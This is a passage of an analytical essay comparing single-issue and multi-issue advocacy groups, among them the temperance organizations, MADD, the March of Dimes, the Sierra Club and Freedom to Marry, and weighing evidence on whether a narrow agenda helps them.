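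Garcia also described how protesters could help lobbyists. When county officials privately promised to support an anti-discrimination law while telling conservatives something else, Equality Illinois tipped off the protest group Queer Nation. Its members disrupted a board meeting by throwing waffles to mock the officials for waffling. Garcia sat quietly in a suit, and the board's president soon called to ask how they could move forward.

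Levitsky did not measure whether this division of labor won better policies. She also selected groups that were well known for their specialties, so the study would have missed any that specialized and failed. Most of the groups specialized in a tactic or a constituency rather than an issue. For example, a lobbying group and a protest group may both work for the same anti-discrimination law. The study therefore supports dividing up the work on a shared cause more than limiting an organization to one cause.

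It also found a drawback to narrow agendas. Leaders of organizations for gay people of color said their members cared as much about racial discrimination and affirmative action as about same-sex marriage or military service, and that the large advocacy groups neglected the racial issues. Most still valued the large groups' legal and lobbying work, but they had founded their own organizations, and almost everyone who came to their events was a person of color.

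## Temperance and drunk driving: three organizations compared

Lobbying researchers have not directly compared broad and narrow organizations, but historians of American temperance often have. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Anti-Saloon League both wanted to ban alcohol. The Union also campaigned for women's suffrage, labor reform and much else, while the League judged candidates only on alcohol. The League usually gets most of the credit for the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from 1920. The League's success looks like the best historical argument for having a single issue, but the two organizations differed in many other ways.

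### "Do Everything"

Frances Willard led the Union from 1879 until her death in 1898. According to the encyclopedia article *Willard, Frances E. (1839–1898)*, her slogan "Do everything" originally referred to tactics, such as lobbying, petitions and publicity. Over the 1880s it came to mean that social problems were connected and that reformers had to attack them together. Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler* counts about twenty other issues, from government ownership of utilities to vegetarianism, and concludes that they diluted the Union's message.

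Some of the Union's own members agreed, comparing the movement to a river that would be ruined if it flowed into many channels. Willard replied in *The Do Everything Policy* (1893) that the Nile is the most useful of rivers because Egyptian farmers spread its water over as many fields as possible. She also argued that a country at war has to fight its enemy's allies, and she thought the liquor trade's allies included gambling houses, brothels, parts of the press and the political parties.

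This is a reasonable argument for taking on an issue that stands in the way of the main goal. Suffrage is a good example, because the Union expected women to vote against alcohol. But Willard also held that every question of reform had a "temperance aspect" for the Union to deal with, which gives an organization no way to decide what to leave out.

The Union's membership grew from 26,843 in 1879 to 149,527 in 1890, according to Halsall (1998) in *Woman's Christian Temperance Union*. It grew only 13% in the 1890s, then doubled to 345,949 by 1921. The slow decade came after Willard widened the agenda, and the Union focused more on prohibition after she died, so the broader agenda may have held back recruitment. The severe depression that began in 1893 could also explain the slowdown, as could the Union's age, since young organizations usually grow faster than established ones.

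The Union also lost members to a rival. Its Cleveland branch left in 1885, and by 1892 a national breakaway union was active in 21 states and the District of Columbia. Case Western Reserve University's *Woman's Christian Temperance Union, Non-Partisan, of Cleveland* attributes the branch's departure to the Union's endorsement of the Prohibition Party and describes the breakaway union's activities as similar to the original's. These members apparently objected to the party endorsement rather than to the number of issues the Union worked on.

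The Union's broad agenda brought it some victories. It campaigned for state laws that required schools to teach the dangers of alcohol, raised the age of sexual consent, and banned tobacco sales to minors. The political scientists Adam Chamberlain and Alixandra Yanus found that these laws were more likely to pass where Republicans controlled the whole state legislature. States with more Union members were also more likely to pass the consent and tobacco laws. The Union may have had the most members where reform was already popular, so its pressure may not explain the whole pattern. Still, judging the Union only by national prohibition would overlook any part it played in passing those two laws.

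Suffrage leaders were less sure they wanted the Union's help. Frances Willard House's *Continuing Willard's Work* describes an 1899 letter in which Carrie Chapman Catt, a leader of the national suffrage association, asked the Union to step back. Her association feared that men who liked to drink would vote against suffrage if they associated it with prohibition. An organization that takes up another movement's issue can turn its own opponents against that movement.

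### The League's one question

The minister Howard Hyde Russell founded the Anti-Saloon League in Ohio in 1893. Wayne Wheeler, one of its first full-time employees, later became its most powerful figure. Westerville History Museum's *Anti-Saloon League Is Formed* describes the League's rules for elections. If both candidates were "dry", meaning opposed to alcohol, the League stayed out of the race. If only one was dry, it tried to defeat the other. If neither was dry, it looked for a dry candidate to run in one party's primary.

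The League opposed 70 sitting members of the Ohio legislature, nearly half the total, and all of them lost. It then opposed Governor Myron Herrick, who had insisted on changes to the League's bill allowing voters to ban saloons locally. Herrick had won in 1903 by the largest margin in the state's history. The League held more than 300 rallies against him, and in 1905 he lost while every other Republican running statewide won. A general swing against Republicans therefore could not explain his defeat, though some voters may have had other complaints about him.

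Wheeler relied on a minority of single-issue voters to swing elections, a tactic that later helped the NRA. It works only when voters choose between candidates, because a dry minority loses a referendum on alcohol. Ohio State University's *Ohio Dry Campaign* notes that voters in the League's home state narrowly rejected statewide prohibition as late as 1917, before approving it in 1918.

The League raised money through Protestant churches and from wealthy donors. John D. Rockefeller gave it more than $350,000, according to Spartacus Educational's *Anti-Saloon League*. As the 1916 elections approached, the League's annual political spending exceeded $50 million in 2010 prices, and its 50,000 workers included lecturers, fundraisers and vote counters. A small organization that copied the League's focus on a single issue would not gain its funding or workforce by doing so.

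Despite its reputation for being narrow, the League also took up issues other than alcohol. Before 1913, liquor taxes supplied as much as 40% of the federal government's revenue, which gave Congress a strong reason to keep alcohol legal. Smithsonian magazine reports that the League worked with Western populists to ratify the income tax amendment, which removed this obstacle. The League's leader Purley Baker called women's suffrage "the antidote" to the liquor industry's efforts.

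Both moves follow Willard's reasoning that reformers must sometimes attack the enemy's allies. The League was more selective, and it kept these issues out of its public campaigns and its test for candidates. A politician who hated the income tax could still win the League's support by voting dry. The Union could not have done this, because it told the public about all its causes.

### Who won the Eighteenth Amendment?

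Historians disagree about how much the Union contributed. Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011) credits it with bringing millions of women into politics but argues that it did little to move the country toward a ban. The historian K. Austin Kerr writes that the League succeeded by working with the Union and other dry groups. The school lessons are one way the Union could have helped without getting credit, though nobody has measured how many votes they changed. A child who took them at 12 in 1890 was 39 when Congress approved the amendment, and might have been voting for the League's candidates for years.

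The Union could not have copied the League's main method in any case. Macmillan's *Frances Willard and the Woman’s Christian Temperance Union* points out that in 1890 only Wyoming let women vote in national elections, so most Union members had no votes to withhold. Republicans and Democrats could both accept the League's support, whereas the Union under Willard endorsed a third party that competed with them. Even if the Union had dropped every issue except alcohol in 1885, it would still have had few voters and been allied with a third party.

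Railroads gave both organizations a reason to seek a national ban, because dry states could close their own breweries but trains kept bringing in liquor from elsewhere. *Rail Liquor* (Woodward-Burns, 2025) describes how the Union and the League lobbied Congress to restrict these shipments, in 1890 and again in 1913, before turning to a constitutional amendment. Congress passed the 1913 law over President Taft's veto, by 246 votes to 95 in the House.

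The First World War probably helped prohibition win the House votes it needed. *Policy Consequences of Civil Society* (Resch and Schneer, 2022) compares House votes on two nearly identical prohibition amendments, one before the United States entered the war and one after. In 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 in favor, far short of the required two-thirds majority. In 1917 it voted 282 to 128 in favor, and the amendment went to the states.

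German Americans had been among the strongest opponents of prohibition, and beer was central to their clubs. During the First World War, governments and hostile neighbors suppressed German-American organizations. Resch and Schneer measured the strength of these organizations in each congressional district, using club directories, newspaper listings and petitions to Congress. They found that suppression mattered most where German Americans were numerous enough to influence a representative but not so numerous that the representative would side with them anyway.

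They estimate that anti-German sentiment and suppression switched between 11 and 30 votes from no to yes. The amendment had only eight votes more than it needed, so even the lower figure would have decided the result. The estimate depends on separating the decline of the clubs from other effects of the war. A representative from a heavily German district might have voted dry to look patriotic even if every local beer hall had stayed open.

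The League had luck, but it was also ready to exploit the war. It published pamphlets that called the liquor trade pro-German and treasonous. While the states were considering the amendment in 1918, Wheeler secretly instigated a Senate investigation of the National German-American Alliance, which had campaigned against prohibition. The hearings revealed that much of the Alliance's money came from brewers. In *Pressure Politics* (1928), a study written during Prohibition, the political scientist Peter Odegard documented the religious intolerance of the League's campaign.

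Sources differ on whether the League's focus on legislators won it a law that most people opposed. Woodward-Burns argues that the national ban went against voters' preferences. But Resch and Schneer cite a 2021 study by Olson and Snyder, which found that state legislators' votes closely followed how their constituents had voted in prohibition referendums. If that is right, the League's influence over legislators came partly from public opinion.

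### After the victory

The states repealed the amendment in 1933. The League's coalition had included people with different motives. The social worker Jane Addams worried about what drink did to the urban poor, the Ku Klux Klan hated immigrants, and the radical Industrial Workers of the World thought liquor kept workers docile. They could all support a ban while disagreeing about what it should cover. According to Humanities, the severity of the Volstead Act, the federal law enforcing the ban, surprised many of the amendment's supporters.

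A coalition held together by one demand can weaken once it has to agree on the details. Repeal also had other causes. Many Americans kept drinking, and the Depression made the lost tax revenue harder to ignore. Ley and Clayton (2018), in *Constitutional Choices*, argue that members of Congress had supported Prohibition partly because it let them give enforcement jobs to their supporters, and that they supported it less after civil service reforms took those jobs away. The League would not have reduced any of these problems much by also campaigning on labor law.

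Wheeler died in 1927, and Time's *To Make a Better Country* reported within months that the League had not been the same since. The Union also lost members after national prohibition passed, but it still exists and works on several issues. This fits the theory that a broad agenda helps an organization survive the loss of one issue. By the more important standard of policy, the League did better for 13 years, until both organizations lost their main achievement.

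### Mothers Against Drunk Driving

In May 1980 a drunk driver killed 13-year-old Cari Lightner as she walked to a church carnival in California. *Lightner, Candy (1946—)* reports that the driver had two previous convictions for driving while intoxicated and still had a valid license. Cari's mother, Candace Lightner, founded Mothers Against Drunk Drivers that year after a police officer told her the driver would probably never go to jail. She later changed "Drivers" in the name to "Driving".

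Drunk driving was then killing more than 70 people a day in the United States but received little national attention, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving celebrates its 25th anniversary*. MADD centered its campaign on victims and their families. Mothers told their stories to legislators and reporters, and schools held assemblies with police officers, bereaved relatives and wrecked cars. In a 1983 poll, 84% of Americans had heard of MADD.

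MADD's size is hard to establish. Exploros' *Effective Participation Case Study* gives it 300,000 members in 1984, while Arlington Magazine's *An Impaired Motorist, a Child Lost and a Mother’s Fight* gives it some 2 million in 1985, with more than 400 chapters. Another account of its early growth gives just over 50,000. MADD is unlikely to have grown nearly sevenfold in a year, so the sources probably counted different people, such as donors in one and active members in another.

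A narrow aim cannot fully explain MADD's success. Remove Intoxicated Drivers (RID), which Doris Aiken founded in New York in 1978, had the same aim before MADD did but never became nearly as well known. MADD also worked on an unusually easy issue. The sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson called the campaign against drunk driving a "consensus movement", one with wide public support and little organized opposition. Police departments and schools could help without taking sides in a political dispute. An organization that threatens a large industry would not get the same help, even if it were just as focused.

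For *Grass-Roots Activism and the Drunk Driving Issue* (1987), Weed surveyed officers of local MADD chapters by telephone in 1984 and 1985. Most were married women with a moderate level of education who were active in other community organizations. Many had lost relatives in crashes or had been victims themselves. Although MADD worked on a single issue, it therefore depended on people with several interests to keep its chapters going.

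In *Understanding activist leadership effort in the movement opposing drinking and driving* (2011), Dorius and McCarthy asked why some leaders of MADD and RID chapters worked longer hours than others. Leaders put in more hours in chapters that supported victims and in those with a more complex formal structure, and the full model explained 45% of the variation in effort. Hardworking leaders may have set up the victim services and committees themselves, so it is unclear which came first. In *Strategy Matters* (2004), Edwards and McCarthy studied why some chapters lasted and others closed, and argued that the value of a chapter's social connections could depend on its strategy.

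Like the NRA's training programs, MADD's victim support gives people a reason to take part even when no bill is pending. It also shows that an organization can do several kinds of work on one issue. But MADD's chapters all had the same agenda, so comparing them cannot show whether a narrow agenda helped.

### Laws and deaths

MADD's best-known victory was a 1984 federal law that withheld highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. State legislators had resisted a higher drinking age, partly for economic reasons, so MADD turned to Congress. Lightner lobbied members personally while chapters sent letters and telegrams. Congress used highway money because it could not easily set a drinking age itself. In 2000 it used the same threat to make states adopt a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08% for drivers, which MADD had also sought. Many states had allowed 0.10%.

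Accounts of MADD's achievements often credit it with the whole fall in alcohol-related traffic deaths since 1980. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that annual deaths fell by 6,000 (20%) in MADD's first five years and by about half by 2015, saving about 300,000 lives in total. MADD says it has helped save nearly 330,000.

The total of 300,000 averages roughly 8,600 a year over 35 years. That is about what one would get by assuming that deaths would otherwise have stayed at their 1980 level and counting each year's entire drop below that level as lives saved. But safer cars, wider seat belt use and better emergency medicine also prevented drunk-driving deaths.

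The share of traffic deaths that involve alcohol is a better measure than the number of those deaths, because safer cars should reduce traffic deaths both with and without alcohol involved. *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) and Traffic Safety* puts this share at about 42% fifteen years after MADD's founding, down from well over half in the early 1980s. Something specific to alcohol therefore changed, but it could have been the laws, policing, attitudes, or the falling number of young adults after the baby boom.

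Studies of individual laws offer stronger evidence because states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had changed a law with states that had not yet. In 2001 Ruth Shults and colleagues reviewed this research for a US public health task force and found that the 0.08% limit typically reduced alcohol-related deaths by about 7%. Raising the drinking age reduced alcohol-related crashes among the affected age group, and lowering it increased them, by roughly 10% to 16%.

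These effects are valuable but account for only part of the decline. If people aged 18 to 20 were involved in 15% of alcohol-related deaths, a 16% reduction among them would lower the total by 2.4%. Adding the effect of the 0.08% limit would bring the reduction to about 9%. Deaths fell by about 50%, so more than four-fifths of the decline must have had other causes.

The timing is another reason not to give the 1984 law too much credit. States did not start to lose highway money under it until 1986, after the 20% fall had already happened. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum reported in 2009 that the national effect of the higher drinking age came from states that had raised it before Congress pressured them. States that acted under pressure saw little benefit, perhaps because they enforced the law less strictly. MADD's greatest legislative victory may therefore have saved fewer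 lives than its supporters think.

MADD could still have saved many lives in other ways. It may have persuaded some of the early states to act, and it helped make drunk driving shameful, which could have deterred people even in states that passed no new laws. Estimating MADD's own effect would require comparing similar communities with and without chapters. Even then, a community that had just suffered a terrible crash might be more likely to start a chapter and also to drive more carefully.

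### From drunk driving to underage drinking

In 1990 MADD set a goal of cutting alcohol's share of traffic deaths 20% by 2000. It reached this goal in 1997, according to Wikipedia's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving*, and in 1999 its board voted unanimously to add the prevention of underage drinking to its mission. MADD had already held a national youth summit on the subject in 1997, which 435 teenagers attended. The early success may have encouraged the board to look for new work, but the change also followed naturally from the campaign for a drinking age of 21.

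In 2002 Lightner called MADD "far more neo-prohibitionist than I had ever wanted or envisioned", as quoted in InfluenceWatch's *Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD)*. She said she had started it to deal with drunk driving, not alcohol in general. She had left in 1985, so the new mission cannot have caused her departure. Critics could point out that she had briefly worked for a restaurant trade group on alcohol-related issues, though about a decade before these remarks.

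Lightner's distinction is harder to apply than it sounds. The 1984 law she fought for also restricts drinking in general, since it stops a 20-year-old from buying a beer even if they plan to walk home. In that sense, MADD's focus started to widen while she was still in charge. After she defended the drinking age in a television debate, the National Youth Rights Association wrote in *Why Candice Lightner isn’t helping to prevent drunk driving* that campaigners like her were distracting MADD from its original mission, which was close to her own complaint about MADD.

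MADD did not become prohibitionist in the League's sense. Its new mission concerned people already too young to buy alcohol legally, and it later partnered with the brewer Anheuser-Busch, which the League would never have considered. But a moderate drinker who hates drunk driving might reasonably wonder whether an organization that fights underage drinking disapproves of them too.

MADD had started with drunk driving and expanded into other alcohol issues. Lightner later expanded into other kinds of dangerous driving instead, founding We Save Lives in 2011 to campaign against drunk, drugged and distracted driving. MADD eventually added drugged driving to its mission too. Drivers who text may dislike Lightner's campaign against distracted driving, but supporting it probably implies less about a person's way of life than supporting a campaign about drinking does.

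MADD's income doesn't reliably show whether widening its mission helped. Its budget was already more than $12 million under Lightner, according to Georgia Highlands College, and any later rise could reflect its fame, its fundraising or inflation. Its influence on policy is easier to trace. Congress acted on the 0.08% limit a year after the mission changed. MADD then helped pass state laws requiring convicted drunk drivers to use ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking. In 2021 it supported a provision in the federal infrastructure law that directed regulators to require impaired-driving prevention technology in new cars.

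Taking on a new issue evidently did not stop MADD from winning. But all these victories were on its original issue, and the campaign for the 0.08% limit began before 1999, so they are not evidence that the new issue made MADD stronger.

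## Widening, holding or closing: the March of Dimes, the Sierra Club and Freedom to Marry

MADD took on underage drinking while drunk drivers were still killing thousands of people a year. An organization that has solved its original problem has a harder choice, between finding new work and closing. The March of Dimes found new work after it helped defeat polio, while Freedom to Marry closed once same-sex couples could marry throughout the United States. The Sierra Club widened its agenda while its original work was still unfinished, and in 2025 an argument about the results reached the front page of the *New York Times*.

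### The March of Dimes after polio

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio and chose his former law partner, Basil O'Connor, to run it. The foundation later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. It was mainly a health charity that paid for research and patient care, so its experience may not fully apply to groups that campaign for laws. But few organizations have achieved their original goal so completely or planned so carefully for what came next.

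*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the foundation planned for its future. In 1951, when Jonas Salk began developing a polio vaccine, O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors learning that his car was about to become obsolete. He hired an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to worry about the foundation's future. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 Americans and the foundation's volunteers on its behalf. Columbia University researchers interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The Columbia sociologist David Sills studied the volunteers in his 1957 book *The Volunteers*. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* links the book to the problem of what happens to volunteers' energy once they have done their job.

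The foundation's structure made a new mission possible. Its national headquarters led 3,100 county chapters, whose largely middle-class volunteers collected small donations from tens of millions of people. Because none of this depended on polio, headquarters could set a new goal for every chapter, and volunteers could raise money for another disease in the same way. The two studies suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other health programs if it kept these features.

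A charity with more independent chapters might not have managed it. The national officials of the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation at first agreed to join forces with O'Connor's organization, but their chapters voted to remain separate.

Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new program and found 16 urgent health problems. The leaders rejected old age partly because they thought the public saw it as a welfare matter, and mental illness partly because volunteers would have had little to do. In July 1958 O'Connor announced that the foundation would be a "flexible force", not confined to any particular disease, and would add arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system to its work.

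The new program did not inspire the public, who saw arthritis as an inevitable part of aging and knew little about birth defects. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor ended the patient aid program in 1960, headquarters merged chapters to save money, and many volunteers left.

Baghdady and Maddock partly blame the breadth of the new mission for the fall in donations, but most of the fall probably came earlier. Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, and the foundation's total revenue was only $35 million in 1958, the year it announced the wider program. Donations had therefore fallen by at least 45% at about the time the public first heard of the program, so it cannot have started the decline, though it also failed to stop it. O'Connor thought people identified the March of Dimes with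 polio and gave less as polio became rarer.

In 1964 the March of Dimes gave up its arthritis program to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation. With polio under control, the March of Dimes then concentrated on birth defects, and in 1965 its contributions rose for the first time in a decade. This is some evidence that focus helped, but the March of Dimes also expanded its public education and started training volunteers at about the same time. Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard health score for newborns, had been touring the country to explain birth defects, which many families hid. Donors might have responded to her work even if the arthritis program had continued. Arthritis also already had its own charity, which resented the March of Dimes for entering the field, while birth defects were closer to an issue niche.

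The March of Dimes's revenue barely changed in real terms between 1958 and 2008. It had reached $244 million by 2008, but consumer prices had risen about sevenfold over those fifty years. After adjusting for inflation, the 2008 revenue was only about half of what donors gave in 1954. The number of chapters had fallen from 3,100 to 52.

The impact of its work after polio is harder to judge. In 1976 it called for a regional network of intensive care units for premature babies. March of Dimes' *A president's cause changed babies' lives forever* credits research breakthroughs with helping to save thousands of babies. Nobody knows how much of this work other charities or the government would have paid for if the foundation had closed in 1955. Its new goals also have no equivalent of the polio vaccine, because premature birth has many causes.

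The organization has since widened its mission again to include preventing maternal deaths and closing health gaps between groups, according to March of Dimes' *Our mission*. March of Dimes' *Help us improve the health of all moms and babies* reports that the organization advocated for 106 pieces of state legislation and invested $6.5 million in research in a recent year. But every addition to the mission concerns pregnancy or infancy, so a donor can still easily explain what the organization is for.

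### The Sierra Club's changing boundaries

The Sierra Club has widened its agenda several times since its founding in 1892. Karpf (2025), in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement to suit its own purposes*, writes that the club worked almost entirely on public lands for roughly its first sixty years. In the 1960s it added pesticides and toxic waste. One director, Alexander Hildebrand, thought this diluted the club's work. He dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book had warned about pesticides, as "some woman who is not a scientist". In the 1990s the club took up environmental justice, which concerns the unequal burden of pollution on poor and minority communities, and from about 2005 it concentrated on climate change.

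Karpf, a political scientist who sits on the club's board, says that complaints about lost focus can look wrong later. The example of pesticides supports him, since few environmentalists would now call them a distraction. But pesticides, pollution and climate change are all environmental problems, and the causes that led to the recent dispute are further from the club's original work. According to the *New York Times* investigation, quoted in Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025), the club's leaders embraced racial justice, labor rights, gay rights and immigrant rights during Donald Trump's first term, when it was "flush with donations". The club also supports abortion rights.

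The Sierra Club's troubles became public in 2025. In a June letter, a group of managers warned the leadership that the club was in a "downward spiral". The board approved a $144 million budget that month by 10 votes to 5, and days later the club announced about 30 layoffs, its second round of the year, according to the staff's union, the Progressive Workers Union (2025). The union then filed a complaint accusing the club of using layoffs to get rid of union leaders, which the club denied (Bravender, 2025, *Sierra Club union says layoffs broke the law*). In August the board fired the executive director, Ben Jealous, over allegations of sexual harassment and mismanagement. In November the *Times* published its investigation, "The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart."

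Loren Blackford, who had replaced Jealous, called the article a hit piece. In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, Blackford (2025) denies that the club ever had 108 employees working only on equity, and says it spent $1.5 million on the 2024 elections rather than nothing. She also argues that equity helps the club win, because environmental victories will be limited if only a narrow group of people care about the climate.

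Blackford's reply on money is only partly convincing. She says the *Times* made the decline look worse by ignoring an accounting rule that requires charities to record all of a multi-year gift as income in the year it arrives. A $30 million gift meant to last three years would appear as $30 million of income in the first year and nothing in the next two, even if the charity spent $10 million each year. A campaign that brought in many such gifts raised the club's donations to a record in 2019, so a comparison with that year does exaggerate the fall.

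She also points out that the club raised $20 million more in 2024 than in 2017. But consumer prices rose by about 28% between those years, so the increase outpaced inflation only if the club raised less than about $71 million in 2017. It probably raised more than that, given its 2025 budget of $144 million, so its real income probably fell.

Membership is even harder to compare. Blackford counts 3.38 million members and supporters, including people on active email lists. She says the club has changed how it counts members and now focuses on currently active people. That change could lower the total even if nobody quit. The total could also hide a loss of dues-paying members, because it includes people who only receive emails. Blackford says membership is growing again in *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself* (McDonnell, 2026).

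### What else could have hurt the club

Donations to environmental groups often surge when a hostile president first takes office. Karpf compares Trump's first term to Ronald Reagan's. In both, supporters who had taken environmental protection for granted suddenly felt it was threatened and gave money. Each president's second victory was less of a shock, so it brought in fewer supporters. On this account, the Sierra Club would have lost some income after Trump's first term even if it had never mentioned immigration.

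Other groups' finances support this explanation. McDonnell reports that many environmental organizations have had financial problems because of falling small donations, federal funding cuts, changes in large donors' priorities and expensive lawsuits. In February 2026, for example, a North Dakota judge ruled that Greenpeace must pay $345 million to a pipeline company. The Sierra Club could therefore have run short of money even without an unusually broad agenda.

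Karpf also blames the pandemic for more than half of the breakdown in trust and cooperation inside the club. Volunteers help run the Sierra Club at every level, alongside hundreds of paid staff, and elect much of its leadership from among themselves. When meetings moved online, people who had to make decisions together lost the chance to get to know each other. Karpf is guessing, and he has an interest in defending the club, but the structure he describes could plausibly make any disagreement harder to settle.

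Some of the disputes had little to do with how many issues the club worked on. The club raised staff salaries in the late 2010s and later introduced a process for handling internal complaints, which many people disliked. A group that worked only on national parks could have made both mistakes. The club's 2020 blog post criticizing the early writings of its founder, John Muir, was about its own history and contained no requests to legislators. Positions on policing or the Middle East are better evidence of a wider agenda, and McDonnell reports that debates on these subjects drew attention away from closing coal plants.

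The effect on policy is unclear. Karpf suggests that Trump's return to power would have left the climate movement in serious trouble even if groups had kept to environmental issues. This is probably right about federal policy, but it does not show that the club used its money and volunteers well. The club was still winning some fights. It kept up its campaign against coal plants, long funded mainly by Michael Bloomberg, and in early 2026 a Texas judge threw out a large defamation suit that ExxonMobil had brought against it and other groups. In February it joined about a dozen organizations in suing the Environmental Protection Agency over the repeal of the legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases. None of this shows whether a club with a narrower focus would have won more.

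A better test would track donations, staff departures and volunteer hours at several environmental groups from 2016 to 2026, including some that had avoided unrelated issues. If the groups that had avoided them lost as much as the Sierra Club, the donation cycle would be the likelier cause. If they lost much less, the *Times*'s explanation would look stronger. Until someone does this, the evidence supports at most the conclusion that the wider agenda probably added to the club's internal conflicts, and may have cost it some supporters, during a period when it would have struggled anyway.

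### Did unrelated positions make environmentalism partisan?

Some critics argue that environmental groups made it harder to build bipartisan coalitions by taking progressive positions on issues such as abortion. A conservative who wants to protect a forest may not want to join an organization that campaigns against their other beliefs. Republican legislators may also stop trying to please such a group, as many Democrats did with the NRA.

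Karpf says the causation ran the other way: Republican leaders turned against environmental policy, and the movement became more openly progressive after it saw no direct way back to the bipartisanship of the 1970s. This fits the finding by Crosson and colleagues that groups take positions on more issues when the parties fight harder over the groups' core issue. The timing of the club's most recent additions also favors Karpf's account, since the parties were already far apart on climate change before the club made them during Trump's first term.

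Both accounts could be partly true. When Republicans are hostile, an environmental group has less to lose by siding with Democrats on other issues, which then gives the remaining sympathetic Republicans a reason to leave. The club's earlier positions may have contributed to this, but Republican politicians also faced pressure from fossil fuel companies, conservative media and their own party leaders.

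If the Sierra Club lost Republican support mainly because of its positions on unrelated issues, Republicans should have stayed on good terms with environmental groups that avoided such positions. If those groups lost Republican support just as quickly, the club's views on abortion and immigration probably made little difference to the party as a whole, though they could still matter locally. Blackford told McDonnell that the club depends on having chapters across the country, partly because local members give it the right to sue in almost any court. A position that drives away few members in California may drive away many in Wyoming, where the club might need them for a lawsuit.

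### How Freedom to Marry kept to one issue

The lawyer Evan Wolfson founded Freedom to Marry because established gay rights groups treated marriage as a low priority. When three couples in Hawaii wanted to challenge the state's ban in 1990, both the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Lambda Legal, where Wolfson worked, declined the case. A local lawyer took it, and in 1993 the state's supreme court ruled in the couples' favor. *Philanthropy’s Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) describes how the ruling persuaded national groups that marriage was worth pursuing, and how a conservative backlash then made some of them cautious again.

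The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund gave Wolfson $2.5 million in 2001 to start an organization that would work only on marriage. It had first offered $10 million if others would match it, but Wolfson couldn't find the matching money. Freedom to Marry opened in 2003 and had five staff and annual revenue of at most $1.5 million until 2009. After voters in California and Maine overturned marriage rights, it grew to about 40 staff, and its revenue reached $12.2 million in 2014.

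Freedom to Marry's strategy was to win same-sex marriage in enough states, and persuade enough of the public, to make the Supreme Court willing to settle the question nationally. It left most of the lawsuits to multi-issue organizations, including the ACLU, Lambda Legal and Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders (GLAD), which won the first lasting victory, in Massachusetts, in 2003. Freedom to Marry concentrated on public opinion and state campaigns, and passed some of the money it raised to other groups. In 2012 it put more than $5 million into ballot campaigns in Maine, Minnesota and Washington. Maryland did not meet its conditions for funding, so the Human Rights Campaign, the largest gay rights lobbying group, supported the campaign there. Supporters of same-sex marriage won the votes in all four states.

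Having one issue made Freedom to Marry persistent. In 2004 voters in 11 states approved bans on same-sex marriage, and some leading gay rights groups considered retreating from the issue. A group that also works on job discrimination can move its staff to that when marriage looks hopeless, which may well be sensible, but Freedom to Marry had no other issue to move to. Its donors were also persistent, and in 2005 a foundation run by the software entrepreneur Tim Gill called the major groups to Denver to agree on a plan. Matt Coles of the ACLU, a multi-issue organization, was the main author of the plan they adopted.

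Groups working on the same single issue still disagreed on strategy. The American Foundation for Equal Rights (AFER), founded in 2009, also worked only on marriage, and it immediately challenged California's ban on same-sex marriage in federal court. Nine major gay rights groups publicly opposed a federal lawsuit, fearing that an early defeat at the Supreme Court would set the movement back. Freedom to Marry also thought the country wasn't ready. The case restored same-sex marriage in California in 2013, though on procedural grounds that left other states' bans in place.

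### Who deserves the credit?

In June 2015 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that same-sex couples could marry in every state. Freedom to Marry credits its own strategy with the movement's success, but also quotes Wolfson saying no organization did it alone.

Soskis considers Freedom to Marry central to the campaign but finds it very hard to divide the credit. The multi-issue groups had spent decades changing attitudes and laws before most of them made marriage a priority. Outsiders also mattered. A private lawyer brought the 2013 case that struck down much of the federal law against recognizing same-sex marriages, after some leading gay rights groups had told the plaintiff it was the wrong time.

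Public opinion was moving too. Freedom to Marry and its partners found that talking about love and commitment worked better than talking about legal benefits. In Maine, support for same-sex marriage rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011, during a public education campaign. But a national poll had already found majority support in August 2010, before the new messages had spread widely, so some of Maine's increase would probably have happened without them.

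Even perfect data might not show how to divide the credit between the lawyers and the campaigners. Suppose the Court would have ruled the other way if either the lawsuits or the change in public opinion had been missing. Each group could then claim the whole victory, because it would not have happened without them. The vote was also so close that the same campaign could have lost with one different justice on the Court.

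Freedom to Marry would have had much more to build without the multi-issue groups' lawyers, members and earlier victories, so its case is weak evidence that single-issue organizations are more effective than multi-issue ones. It is better evidence that a field of multi-issue groups can benefit from adding one single-issue group, especially when the others are tempted to drop that issue.

### Closing after a victory

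Freedom to Marry chose to close rather than expand its mission, according to PinkNews' *Mission accomplished! Freedom to Marry is closing down* (2015). It spent several months winding down, and other nonprofits hired some of its staff, The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2015) reported. It gave its archives to Yale University and set up a website to share lessons with other campaigns, according to the Dallas Voice. AFER decided to close about a month after the ruling, The Advocate (2015) reported.

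Closing was easier for Freedom to Marry than it would have been for the March of Dimes in 1955. Freedom to Marry had dozens of employees rather than thousands of chapters, and it owed no hospital bills. Multi-issue groups with experienced lawyers also remained to defend the ruling. A single-issue organization without such groups in its field would take a greater risk by closing, because opponents can try to reverse a victory, as in Hawaii, where voters approved a constitutional amendment in 1998 that ended the couples' original case.

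### Three reasons to widen

An organization that widens after a win, as the March of Dimes did, has little of its original work left to neglect. It mainly needs to know whether its volunteers, donors and skills will transfer to the new issue. O'Connor's surveys suggested they would, but people who tell an interviewer they might support a new cause don't always donate to it. A small trial campaign would have been a better test.

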